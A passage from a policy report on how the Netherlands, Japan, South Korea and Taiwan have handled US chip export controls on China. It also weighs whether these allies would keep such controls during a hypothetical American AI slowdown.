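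The day before, the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers had issued a declaration in Beijing supporting continued talks on semiconductors and export controls. The declaration did not promise China any machines or loosen any Dutch controls. Global Times, which published Ma's article, has an obvious interest in presenting it as a break with Washington.

At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position, as 이 reports in *EU, 美 대중 반도체 장비 수출 통제 'MATCH 법안'에 공동 반발* (2026). Germany has a stake because Zeiss and TRUMPF supply ASML. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined the meeting by video.

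Two days later in Paris, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise and argued that existing agreements were enough (Dagblad010, *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML*, 2026). French President Emmanuel Macron, standing beside him, said that Europe "must show solidarity" with a member under economic pressure (Chen, *US bid to extend China tech curbs*, 2026). Jetten planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Dutch members of parliament also wrote to Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

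### The case for leaving export policy to the allies

The Dutch argument starts with sovereignty. ASML is central to the country's economy, and the government thinks elected Dutch politicians should decide what the company may export. An ally that lets a foreign law govern its largest technology company will find it hard to refuse the next such law. This objection would apply even if the controls were sensible.

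Dutch ministers also point out that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China and that the government requires licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines. The government describes its controls as among the strictest in Europe. Šefčovič went further and said there was "no leakage", a claim that Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) also reports.

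That claim is too strong. In June 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that one of ASML's most sophisticated machines had reached China. ASML denied this, and Lutnick's accusation alone doesn't prove it. But former ASML engineers reportedly helped build China's EUV prototype, so knowledge has leaked even if machines have not. Washington's main complaint, though, is about legal trade. Even a perfectly enforced control can permit the sale of hundreds of machines that help SMIC make AI chips.

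Sjoerdsma also accused Washington of a double standard for demanding tighter Dutch controls while allowing Nvidia to sell advanced AI chips to China. IO+ notes that the US government takes a quarter of the proceeds from those sales. The double-standard complaint is the hardest for Washington to answer, because a finished chip adds to China's compute far sooner than a lithography machine does. The complaint will be much weaker if Congress passes both the MATCH Act and the bills restricting chip sales.

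ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also argued in October that stricter controls would only speed up Chinese competitors, Stanciuc reports, and its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, repeated the argument in November. Stricter controls probably would speed them up, but perhaps not by much, because China already spends heavily on its own lithography machines and tells its factories to favour domestic tools. For a pause in 2028 or 2029, the loss of ASML's machines would matter sooner than the arrival of better Chinese ones.

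A deeper difference, according to Reiners, is that European governments do not share Washington's interest in holding back Chinese AI, although they have become more wary of China, mostly because of its subsidised exports and its hold over supply chains. Europe even benefits from Chinese models, which give its companies an alternative to the closed American ones. Dutch controls have always had the narrower purpose of keeping sensitive technology away from foreign militaries and protecting national security. dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports that the EU says it shares the American security goal. That goal justifies a ban on EUV machines more easily than a ban on repairing a ten-year-old scanner in a factory that makes chips for washing machines.

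### Japan's quieter position

Japan has as much reason as the Netherlands to object to the bill. Tokyo Electron gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does, and Hamamoto expects the bill to affect Canon, Hitachi High-Tech and SCREEN as well. Yet Japanese ministers have not campaigned publicly against it to the extent the Dutch have.

Japan's caution is partly habit. It wrote its 2023 rules without mentioning China and said it expected the effect on its companies to be limited. Japan also depends on American forces for its defence, and its dispute with China makes this a bad time to quarrel with the United States. The Netherlands can ask the 26 other EU members for support and threaten countermeasures through the EU, while Japan would have to threaten the United States alone.

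Japanese companies have also had less reason to object to the bill since the spring. The first version would have banned sales of cryogenic etching equipment throughout China. These machines cut very deep, narrow holes in chilled wafers, mainly for memory chips, and Tokyo Electron is one of the few companies that sell them. After toolmakers objected, a revised version dropped the countrywide ban, according to TrendForce. Tokyo Electron would still lose business with SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, but it could keep selling the machines to other Chinese customers.

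Japan has stayed silent on the American rules, and TrendForce considers it an open question whether Japan is willing to adopt the same lists of Chinese companies, equipment standards and limits on maintenance. Japan already requires licences for most of the relevant equipment, so it could refuse more of them without a new law or an announcement. It could also approve licences without announcing it, and American officials might not find out until the machines were running.

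## How South Korea and Taiwan have cooperated since 2020

Dutch and Japanese companies sell the machines that make chips, while South Korean and Taiwanese companies sell the chips, so a decision by the South Korean or Taiwanese government can change how much compute China has within months. The chipmakers also have more at stake in China than the toolmakers do, because they own factories there. Samsung makes memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes it in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC runs foundries in Nanjing and Shanghai.

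Both governments rely on the United States for defence. South Korea has a mutual defence treaty and about 28,500 American troops. Taiwan has neither, but the United States is its main backer and arms supplier, according to The Star's *Taiwan says it will lead 'democratic' high-tech supply chain with US*. This makes public defiance like that of the Dutch less likely. But it is hard to tell what either government would choose to do, because most of their cooperation since 2020 has consisted of companies obeying American law.

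### South Korea's factories in China

Samsung's Xi'an factory makes about 40% of the company's NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*). SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian, in a plant it agreed to buy from Intel in 2020, and ordinary working memory in Wuxi. Both companies make their HBM in South Korea, so the Chinese factories contribute little directly to China's AI processors. The factories matter because Washington and Beijing can each use them to pressure South Korea.

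The American rules of October 2022 would have cut these factories off from American tools. Washington gave them a one-year waiver, then made it open-ended in 2023 by treating them as "validated end-users". Suppliers could then ship most American goods to them without applying for a licence each time. EUV machines were an exception, since American objections had already kept SK Hynix from installing one in Wuxi.

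The Trump administration ended the arrangement in August 2025. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. It promised to license what the foreign factories needed to keep running, but not expansions or technology upgrades. The change took effect on 31 December and covered three South Korean-owned plants. In *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), the bureau expected the change to add 1,000 licence applications a year.

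One day before the waivers ran out, Washington gave Samsung and SK Hynix licences covering 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. The electronics distributor IBS Electronics reports that TSMC received one for Nanjing. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) explains that these licences last a year and limit how much equipment the factories can receive. The companies must reapply every year, and American officials can ask for something in return each time.

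The ban on upgrades has been looser in practice than the announcement suggested. Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant from NAND with about 200 layers of memory cells to NAND with 286. It aims to process 5,000 wafers of the new type a month by December 2026 and 40,000 a month by December 2027. SK Hynix has permission to make chips with up to 240 layers in Dalian, where it now makes 192-layer chips. Kwon, citing Reuters, adds that nobody has confirmed how much of the necessary equipment Washington has approved.

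Samsung says it is following American rules and not expanding capacity, which may be true if capacity means the number of wafers. But if nothing else changes, a wafer with 286 layers holds about 43% more data than one with 200, so the factory will produce a good deal more memory. Samsung and SK Hynix are both raising their spending on equipment in China through 2027 while they can still get it, according to Wang (2026), *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*.

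Washington has been stricter about new equipment for Dalian. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, planned to invest about $45 billion in two NAND plants in New York State and wanted to pay for them partly by producing more in China. Its executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August. AsiaOne reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seemed eager for the investment, but Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler would not allow more American tools into China for an expansion.

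Solidigm still didn't have the licences when it dropped the New York plan on 4 December 2026. A weakening NAND market also contributed, according to one of Reuters' sources in The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). The episode shows that American officials will sometimes give up a large investment to maintain restrictions on China. It also shows that South Korean chipmakers bear the consequences. Between 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix both lost share of China's NAND market, while the Chinese company YMTC raised its share from 28% to 38.5%.

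Chinese state media have told South Korean companies that they are paying for American strategy. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, thinks Beijing has an obvious interest in this argument but that the complaint is partly fair. Washington wants the companies to build in America but restricts their factories in China, which earn some of the money to do so. The larger problem for a lead-spending plan is that both pressures fall on the suppliers of HBM, whose help the plan needs most.

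### The ban on selling HBM to China

Until the end of 2024, Samsung could legally sell HBM to Chinese companies. On 2 December the Biden administration added a licence requirement for stacks above a certain bandwidth density, which is the rate at which a stack transfers data divided by its area. The limit was 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, for example, transfers about 819 gigabytes a second and covers about 110 square millimetres:

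819 / 110 ≈ 7.4

That is well over the limit, and the administration said every type of HBM then in production exceeded it. Because South Korean factories use American tools, the foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to HBM stacks made there. The requirement took effect on 31 December.

The ban mainly affected Samsung. SK Hynix was selling most of its HBM to Nvidia, whereas China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, according to Reuters. Chinese companies had been buying ahead since early that year, so Huawei had built up a large stock before the ban. China still asked for relief during trade talks in 2025, the Financial Times reported, which is fairly good evidence that the ban hurts it.

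The rule also did not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, because other rules cover finished AI chips. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that a network of companies had used this gap to supply Huawei with Samsung memory. According to SemiAnalysis, a Taiwanese packaging company attached the HBM to cheap, slow chips with weak solder, and buyers in China then removed it. If that account is right, the memory reached Huawei through both South Korean and Taiwanese supply chains after Samsung had made a sale that looked legal.

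### What Seoul has done on its own authority

South Korea licenses exports with military uses under its Foreign Trade Act, mostly following lists that many countries share. It has not publicly adopted its own version of the American ban on HBM or of the 2022 controls on chipmaking tools. South Korean officials have usually asked for licences and exceptions for their companies, and the companies have obeyed the rules that remained.

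China's restrictions on Micron in May 2023 give some idea of what happens without an American rule. China barred operators of important infrastructure from buying the American company's memory. The Financial Times had reported that American officials wanted Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from taking over the lost sales. No law required the two companies to hold back, and the South Korean government would not publicly promise that they would. Its vice trade minister said publicly that the companies would judge for themselves.

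South Korea does restrict technology transfers. Companies must notify the government or get its approval before transferring a "national core technology" abroad. The category includes advanced memory. Prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with passing DRAM technology to CXMT, the Chinese company most likely to make HBM in volume. South Korea enforces these laws to protect its own industry, but enforcement also slows China's efforts to replace foreign technology with its own. American officials could not do this work themselves, because the engineers, the factories and most of the evidence are in South Korea.

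South Korea is therefore a reliable partner when an American rule covers a product and a large company sells it. There is much less evidence of its reliability on products that no American rule covers.

### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei after 2020

TSMC made the original Ascend 910 AI processor for Huawei until September 2020, when it stopped supplying the company, according to TechPowerUp's *Huawei Obtained Two Million Ascend 910B Dies from TSMC via Shell Companies* (2025). For the next four years, Taiwan looked like the clearest success of American export controls.

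In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian chip-analysis company, took apart a newer Huawei processor and found silicon made by TSMC. The design matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency company Bitmain. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

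Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that Huawei received all of the more than two million chip dies TSMC had made, enough for about a million processors. Each processor is roughly four-fifths as fast as an H100, so together they would equal about 800,000 H100s. The servers in the Supermicro smuggling case could have held at most about 80,000.

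The largest known leak of AI compute to China came through the best-controlled step in the supply chain. Huawei needed only a TSMC customer that was on no blacklist, and did not have to smuggle anything out of Taiwan. The orders were too small to stand out by value. If the fine that Reuters reported, $1 billion or more, was the legal maximum of twice the sales, TSMC had sold at least $500 million worth, or about 0.6% of its 2024 revenue.

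The investigation had produced no official action when Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* appeared in April 2025, and no settlement has become public since. Any penalty might be much smaller than $1 billion. Seagate, for example, was fined 27% of the value of the $1.1 billion of drives it had sold Huawei. At the same rate, sales of $500 million would bring a fine of about $136 million, which would have little effect on TSMC.

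American officials acted quickly to prevent a repetition. In November 2024 they ordered TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. A January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof by presuming that any processor made with a 16 nm or newer process is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches for it. A packaging company can do so by confirming that the chip has too few transistors to be useful for AI.

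One member of the US House has called on the administration to enforce the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. TSMC has warned investors that it cannot guarantee where its chips end up, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China*. The warning is reasonable because a foundry knows the design and the customer but not the final buyer. Taiwanese officials could help by checking who owns and funds the customer.

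### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan's government began adding its own controls in June 2025. It put 601 foreign organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, on a list of buyers to which Taiwanese companies cannot export sensitive high-tech goods without a licence. This changed little for TSMC, which already followed the American blacklist. It mattered more to the smaller Taiwanese companies that build clean rooms and supply chemicals. Bloomberg had reported in 2023 that several of them were working on Chinese chip factories linked to Huawei.

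A list of buyers would not have stopped Sophgo, though, and does not stop a smuggler who ships to an unlisted company in Hong Kong. In June 2026, exporting AI chips to China without authorisation was still not a crime in Taiwan, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) adds that Taiwan's leaders had been uncomfortable about restricting an industry that has given the island the world's fifth-largest stock market.

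Prosecutors could still act in some cases. Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026) reports that in October they indicted ten people accused of reselling military-grade chips from two American companies to Hong Kong for delivery to China. Most countries have long controlled exports of chips with military uses, which may explain why the law covered these chips before it covered Nvidia servers.

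Ten days later the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that Taiwan would add AI chips and servers to its list of controlled goods. Sending them to China without a licence would then be a crime, Bloomberg reported. Offenders could face five years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the ministry also plans to align Taiwan's rules with the American foreign direct product rule.

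By one measure, Taiwan has been the slowest of the four governments to follow American controls. It announced its criminal ban four years after the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022, while the Netherlands and Japan matched American controls on chipmaking machines in less than a year. But TSMC obeyed the American rules throughout those four years, or at least tried to, whereas ASML kept selling whatever Dutch law allowed. The new law should matter most for traders and server makers, because they have less to fear from American penalties than TSMC does.

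### The January 2026 trade deal

Taiwan adopted its new controls partly in exchange for a trade agreement with the United States. On 15 January 2026 the United States agreed to cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. In return, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, mostly in chips and AI. The Taiwanese government will guarantee up to another $250 billion in credit for them. The Taipei Times reported that Taiwan's negotiator, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, expected the guarantees to need only $6.25 billion to $10 billion of actual funding.

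The agreement also rewards chipmakers for building in America. While a factory is under construction, its owner can import chips equal to 2.5 times its planned capacity without paying extra tariffs. Once the factory is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times (Nusca, 2026, *U.S. and Taiwan reach a chippy new trade agreement*). Lutnick threatened a 100% tariff on companies that did not build in the United States.

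Suppose a company builds an American factory with capacity for 20,000 wafers a month. It can import 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. If it then imports its full quota and runs the factory at full capacity, the factory supplies 20,000 of the company's 50,000 wafers a month, or 40%. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet the same share of American demand for advanced chips.

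TSMC first committed $65 billion to Arizona, then added $100 billion in March 2025. In July 2026 it added another $100 billion, for a total of $265 billion and 12 factories and packaging plants, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*. The announcement gives no completion date. TSMC expected to spend between $52 billion and $56 billion on equipment and buildings worldwide in 2026. If it spent half that amount in Arizona every year, it would take about ten years to spend $265 billion.

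### When Washington might need Taiwan less

About 90% of the most advanced processors still came from Taiwan in May 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). TSMC was running one of the six factories it then planned in Arizona, reportedly with high yields. The Trump administration wants to shift 40% of capacity by the end of the president's term in January 2029. Taiwanese officials have called a shift of that size impossible.

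The two governments may be referring to different totals. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in 2025 that about 30% of the company's capacity for 2 nm and newer chips would be in Arizona once the plants then planned were finished. American customers account for about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue. If they buy the same share of its newest chips, the Arizona plants could fill 40% of their orders for those chips (0.30 / 0.75) with far less than 40% of TSMC's capacity. But those plants will not all be running by January 2029.

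The table lists the published plans and forecasts, most of which predate the July 2026 expansion. Their percentages measure different things, so they do not form a single series.

| Date | Leading-edge production in the US | Advanced packaging in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | One TSMC factory, making 4 nm chips | Little; most AI processors made in Arizona go to Taiwan for packaging |
| 2027–28 | TSMC's second factory begins making 3 nm chips | The American company Amkor plans to open a plant in Arizona in early 2028 |
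| 2030 | 15% of combined Taiwanese and US capacity at 5 nm and below, according to Kung | TSMC's first American packaging plant should be running |
| 2032 | 28% of world capacity below 10 nm, including Intel and Samsung, in a 2024 industry forecast | No reliable forecast |
| 2036 | 20% on the same measure that Kung used for 2030 | No reliable forecast |

Packaging is probably the more important column. AI processors are valuable, but they use few wafers compared with phones and computers. Take a factory that makes 20,000 wafers a month, and suppose each wafer yields 40 working pieces of silicon of the largest size. At two pieces per processor, the factory could make 4.8 million AI processors a year:

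20,000 × 12 × 40 / 2 = 4,800,000

That is comparable to Nvidia's worldwide sales in 2025, so in an emergency a US president could get a large supply of AI processors by ordering a single Arizona factory to make nothing else. Today most of those processors would have to be flown to Taiwan for packaging. Once American plants can package them at scale, perhaps in 2029 or 2030, the United States will still need South Korean memory but will need Taiwan much less for AI, even if four-fifths of advanced production is still there.

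Taiwan is also trying to keep its best technology at home. Officials said in late 2025 that TSMC's foreign factories should stay two generations behind its Taiwanese ones. If they enforce this, the United States could get plenty of chips from Arizona, but not the newest. If a pause comes in 2028 or 2029, the United States will depend on Taiwan nearly as much as it does now.

### What a blockade or a war would stop

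China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. A war could destroy TSMC's factories, and a blockade could close them by cutting off fuel imports. Taiwan imports about 96% of its energy and normally stores less than two weeks' supply of the natural gas that generates much of its electricity. In a power shortage, the government would have to choose between supplying homes, hospitals and chip factories. A sudden loss of electricity also ruins many of the wafers in production.

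China would gain few working factories by invading Taiwan. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could run the company by force, because it depends on constant contact with foreign suppliers for materials, software and repairs. Bloomberg has reported that ASML and TSMC can also disable the EUV machines remotely. An invasion would therefore end the supply of TSMC's chips for everyone. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much.

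The effect on the AI lead is harder to predict. American companies get nearly all their new AI processors from Taiwan, while China already makes many of its own. Suppose the United States has nine times China's compute, and American compute stops growing for a year while China's doubles. The ratio falls to four and a half to one. With algorithms tripling in efficiency each year, halving the ratio shortens the American lead by about 4.6 months, more than allied controls would save during a nine-month pause.

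But China's compute probably would not double. The United States and its allies would have strong reason to cut off HBM, spare parts and servicing immediately, and a war would disrupt Chinese industry in other ways. If China's compute grew by only 20%, the ratio would fall to 7.5 to 1, which is worth about two months at China's new, slower pace. Existing data centres would keep running in both countries. On these figures, a war would probably shorten the American lead but not eliminate it, though a government fighting a war would be unlikely to continue a voluntary pause.

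Taiwan's output is also at risk from events elsewhere. The Stimson Center says that Chinese companies supply nearly all the world's gallium and germanium, and that Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. Chip factories need helium, and in 2026 the war in Iran stopped helium production in Qatar, which had supplied 34% of the world's total.

### Does the chip industry protect the island?

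Many Taiwanese believe that their chip factories make a war less likely. The journalist Craig Addison named this idea the "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. The idea is that the United States has a strong reason to defend Taiwan, because American companies cannot do without its chips, and that China has a reason not to attack, because its own companies would lose them too.

The Stimson Center thinks AI could strengthen the American part. American companies have invested heavily in data centres that need Taiwanese processors, and the January agreement ties the two industries together for years. In the same month, the two governments issued a joint statement supporting the aims of Pax Silica, although Taiwan did not sign its declaration. On this view, TSMC's investment in Arizona deepens the partnership because the new factories rely on Taiwanese engineers and suppliers. Cheng described the deal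 as extending Taiwan's industry abroad, not relocating it.

Critics reply that the United States is spending money to become less dependent on Taiwan. The Stimson Center concedes that American pressure to move production has damaged Taiwanese trust. Taiwan's requirement that its chipmakers keep their foreign factories two generations behind is partly an attempt to preserve its "silicon shield". It may not be enough, because a US president deciding whether to risk a war would care more about having adequate chips than the newest ones.

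The Chinese part is less well supported. China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, and Chinese leaders who thought they were about to lose the island for good might accept severe economic damage. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris argued in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan should therefore make that damage certain by threatening to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. Few Taiwanese politicians want to make that threat, and it would deter less each year as Chinese factories learn to make more of the chips China now buys.

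Export controls further weaken this part of the shield. China's share of TSMC's revenue fell from about 20% in 2019 to 11% in 2024, and China can no longer legally buy TSMC's best AI processors. As Taiwan withholds more advanced chips, China would lose less if the factories stopped, and the United States would lose more by comparison. Cooperation therefore gives American leaders more reason to defend Taiwan, but it also reduces China's incentive to leave the island alone. Taiwanese leaders can accept this trade-off as long as they trust the United States to defend them, which no treaty requires it to do.

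## Would allies keep the controls while the United States slows?

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have restricted sales to China while American companies were developing AI as fast as they could. Washington described the restrictions as a way to stay ahead, and the boom in American spending on AI gave ASML, TSMC and the memory makers plenty of other customers. Under a lead-spending plan, the United States would ask for the same restrictions, or stricter ones, while deliberately letting China catch up. No ally has faced such a request, so the evidence has to come from the allies' incentives and their behaviour in older disputes.

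### What an ally would weigh

An ally has reason to keep its controls as long as

S + P + qF > L + rH

S is the security benefit of the controls to the ally, and P is what the United States gives the ally in return for them, including money, tariff cuts, chips and military protection. F is the harm American penalties would do if the ally dropped its controls, and q is the chance that Washington would impose them. L is the profit the ally's companies lose by not selling to China, minus what they earn by selling the same goods elsewhere. H is the harm from Chinese retaliation, and r is how much the controls raise the chance of it. China's punishment of Japan over Taiwan doesn't count, for example, because Japan would suffer it even without the controls.

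A slowdown would leave part of S unchanged. The Dutch and Japanese governments justify their controls mainly on military grounds, and Chinese weapons need chips whatever American AI companies do. But an ally that also values the American lead in AI would see that lead shrink every month. An ally that fears AI itself would value the controls more, because they would now give safety work more time.

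That fear could outweigh everything else in the formula. The Dutch economy produces about €1.1 trillion a year. If Dutch controls lowered the chance of losing all of it by one percentage point, they would be worth €11 billion, counting only one year's output. That is more than ASML sells in China in a year. A minister who doubts the danger would put this benefit close to zero, and the Dutch government has never based its export policy on it.

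Allied governments would probably trust their own experts on this more than they would trust American officials. Belfield lists Japan and South Korea among the founders of an international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. The Netherlands is represented in the network only through the European Union's AI Office, and Taiwan is not on the list.

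The security benefit each ally gets from its controls also depends on the other allies keeping theirs. If Japan let Nikon sell immersion machines freely to China, Dutch controls would achieve less, so the Dutch government would have less reason to keep them and might drop them too.

If the MATCH Act passes, US rules will cover ASML's machines even if the Netherlands repeals its own controls, so repeal would win back few sales unless the US president also granted licences. The harshest US penalty for repeal, cutting ASML off from American parts, would still hurt TSMC's American customers. They would mind less if they had stopped buying new AI chips, which would make the threat more credible.

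China would be more likely to retaliate during a pause, because every extra machine or stack of memory would help it overtake a rival that had stopped advancing. Beijing could also offer rewards, such as reliable supplies of rare earths for the first country to resume sales. It has the legal tools to do either. CSIS notes that Chinese regulations issued in April 2026 combined export controls and anti-sanctions powers in a single framework.

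### Slowing down without buying fewer chips

How much allied companies would lose in sales depends on the kind of slowdown the United States chooses. The AI Futures Project's simplest rule would make American companies spend all their compute on serving customers, and its milder rule would reserve a quarter for safety research. Under either rule, the companies could keep buying chips. Only a slowdown that cut chip purchases, such as a cap on total compute or a halt to new data centres, would take away the sales that now make up for lost Chinese business.

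Companies order chips for the models they expect to run in a year or two, so investors might stop paying for new data centres if the government froze development of those models. But a company that had to use all its compute to serve customers could lower its prices and attract more of them.

ASML expects its planned capacity to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026). It can make around 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026, plans to add 30% in 2027, and is considering another 30% in 2028, which would bring the total to about 220. While other buyers are waiting, a machine that ASML cannot sell to SMIC can go to a factory outside China.

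ASML has already withstood one large fall in China's share of its machine sales. That share was 47% in the third quarter of 2024 and 42% in the third quarter of 2025, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China*. The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026) puts it at 36% in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 19% in the first quarter of 2026. ASML's total sales in the third quarter of 2026 were €11.7 billion, 55% more than a year earlier, and Quell reports that its net profit more than doubled.

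In October ASML raised its 2026 sales forecast to between €44 billion and €45 billion, with a gross margin of about 56%, as reported in 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026). If China provides 20% of those sales, that is about €8.9 billion. The table applies a hypothetical ban on all sales and servicing in China to these figures. In the second row, ASML sells every machine meant for China to other buyers and loses only its Chinese service income, about €1 billion. In the third, a cut in American purchases also lowers its sales outside China by a quarter.

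| Case | Sales outside China | Sales in China | Total | Sales ASML would gain if China reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 forecast | €35.6 billion | €8.9 billion | €44.5 billion | None |
| Full ban, American purchases continue | €43.5 billion | 0 | €43.5 billion | About €1 billion |
| Full ban, purchases fall | €26.7 billion | 0 | €26.7 billion | €8.9 billion |

At a 56% margin, reopening sales to China would add about €0.6 billion a year to ASML's gross profit in the second case and €5 billion in the third. The Dutch government would receive only part of this gain, through taxes and jobs, but it would also have a large employer with idle factories and a customer eager to buy what they could make. The second case is somewhat optimistic, since JPMorgan expects the MATCH Act's controls to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, which suggests that the company would not find other buyers for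 everything it could no longer sell to China.

Direct sales to the United States made up only about 16% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to CSIS. American demand reaches ASML mainly through TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which buy its machines to make chips for American companies. These chipmakers plan years ahead, and some customers have already told ASML they are interested in machines for 2029 and 2030. The chipmakers might ignore a nine-month dip in demand if they knew when it would end, but a three-year pause would give them time to cancel orders.

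South Korea's memory makers would feel a fall in purchases sooner. CSIS reports a forecast that data centres would account for 70% of demand for memory chips in 2026. If data centres halved their purchases, the industry would lose about a third of its demand. Demand for HBM would fall by a larger share, because nearly all of it goes into AI processors, and Huawei would be eager to buy what American companies no longer wanted. The temptation to sell would therefore be strongest for HBM, which is one of the products whose absence slows China fastest.

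Washington could remove allies' temptation to loosen the controls by compensating their chip companies for lost profit in China. For ASML, this would cost about €5 billion a year, less than 2% of the $320 billion that four American technology companies were spending in 2025, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Tokyo Electron, Samsung and SK Hynix would want compensation too. Washington could also guarantee to buy a minimum number of chips, which would keep factories busy throughout the supply chain.

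The extra chips would also create a safety problem. If American compute normally doubles in a year and purchases continue, companies will finish a nine-month pause with 68% more compute than they had at the start, and they could use all of it to train new models as soon as the pause ended. A government that wanted both allied cooperation and a careful restart would have to limit how companies used the chips after the pause as well as during it.

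### Could the allies race ahead, or hold the Americans back?

An ally could respond to an American pause by building advanced AI itself. None of the four has a leading developer or could easily pay for the largest training runs alone, and a new data centre in South Korea would take longer to build than a three-year pause. It would be quicker to rent chips that American companies had stopped using for training, or to hire those companies' researchers. An American company might also try to move its research to Tokyo or Amsterdam.

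Washington could prevent most of this by applying the slowdown to American companies wherever they operate and to anyone who rents their chips. Allied governments would have to accept the same limits at home, which is a larger request than export restrictions. Belfield's proposal to make access to advanced chips conditional on national regulation would give them some reason to agree.

The allies could also try to make American companies slow down. Taiwan could withhold processors, and South Korea HBM. Assuming again that American compute doubles each year, a complete halt to new chips would leave American companies with about 40% less compute after nine months than otherwise. That would slow them, but they could keep training on the chips they already owned. Withholding Dutch EUV machines would take longer to work, because new machines affect chip supplies only after a year or more.

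Taiwan seems very unlikely to use this power against the country it relies on for protection. South Korea, which hosts American troops, is in a similar position. The Netherlands could count on more support from its neighbours, but withholding ASML's machines would hurt European customers as well. An ally also could not sensibly threaten to resume sales to China if the Americans restarted too early, since that would speed up both sides.

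Allies could more realistically demand information. A government that gives up sales so that American companies can work on safety will want evidence that they are doing so. It might ask for regular reports on how the companies use their compute, access to the results of safety tests, and notice before the pause ends. Washington could agree to all of this without letting an ally delay the restart. Allied inspectors might also help persuade Beijing that the pause was real, though Chinese officials would hardly consider them neutral.

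### Nvidia's sales to China

Allies would also check whether American companies were giving up their own Chinese business. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier American limits, then allowed them after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, personally lobbied for them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", as Phenomenal World recounts. The remark offended Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the chip.

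The December 2025 decision to license the more powerful H200 for sale to China, within a quota tied to American sales, went further. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it "nuts". According to Brookings, no H200s had been sold under the new policy by late February 2026 because the American and Chinese governments were still working on their conditions. Faisal reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China, but earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. At that rate, its Chinese business is about as large as ASML's.

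The H200 licences may therefore have added little to China's compute, but they weakened Washington's case for stricter allied controls. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, accused Washington of a double standard. He also argues that countries should be responsible for their own export controls. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk remarked that this argument "lands harder when Washington can't decide what its own policy is". The Dutch government prefers to assess licences case by case (IO+, *Government clashes with US over strict ASML export rules*), as Washington does for the H200.

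Restricting lithography machines more tightly than finished chips makes some sense in a long competition. A machine can make chips for decades, while a finished chip becomes outdated in a few years, and selling it may keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. In a nine-month pause, however, withholding finished chips is more urgent.

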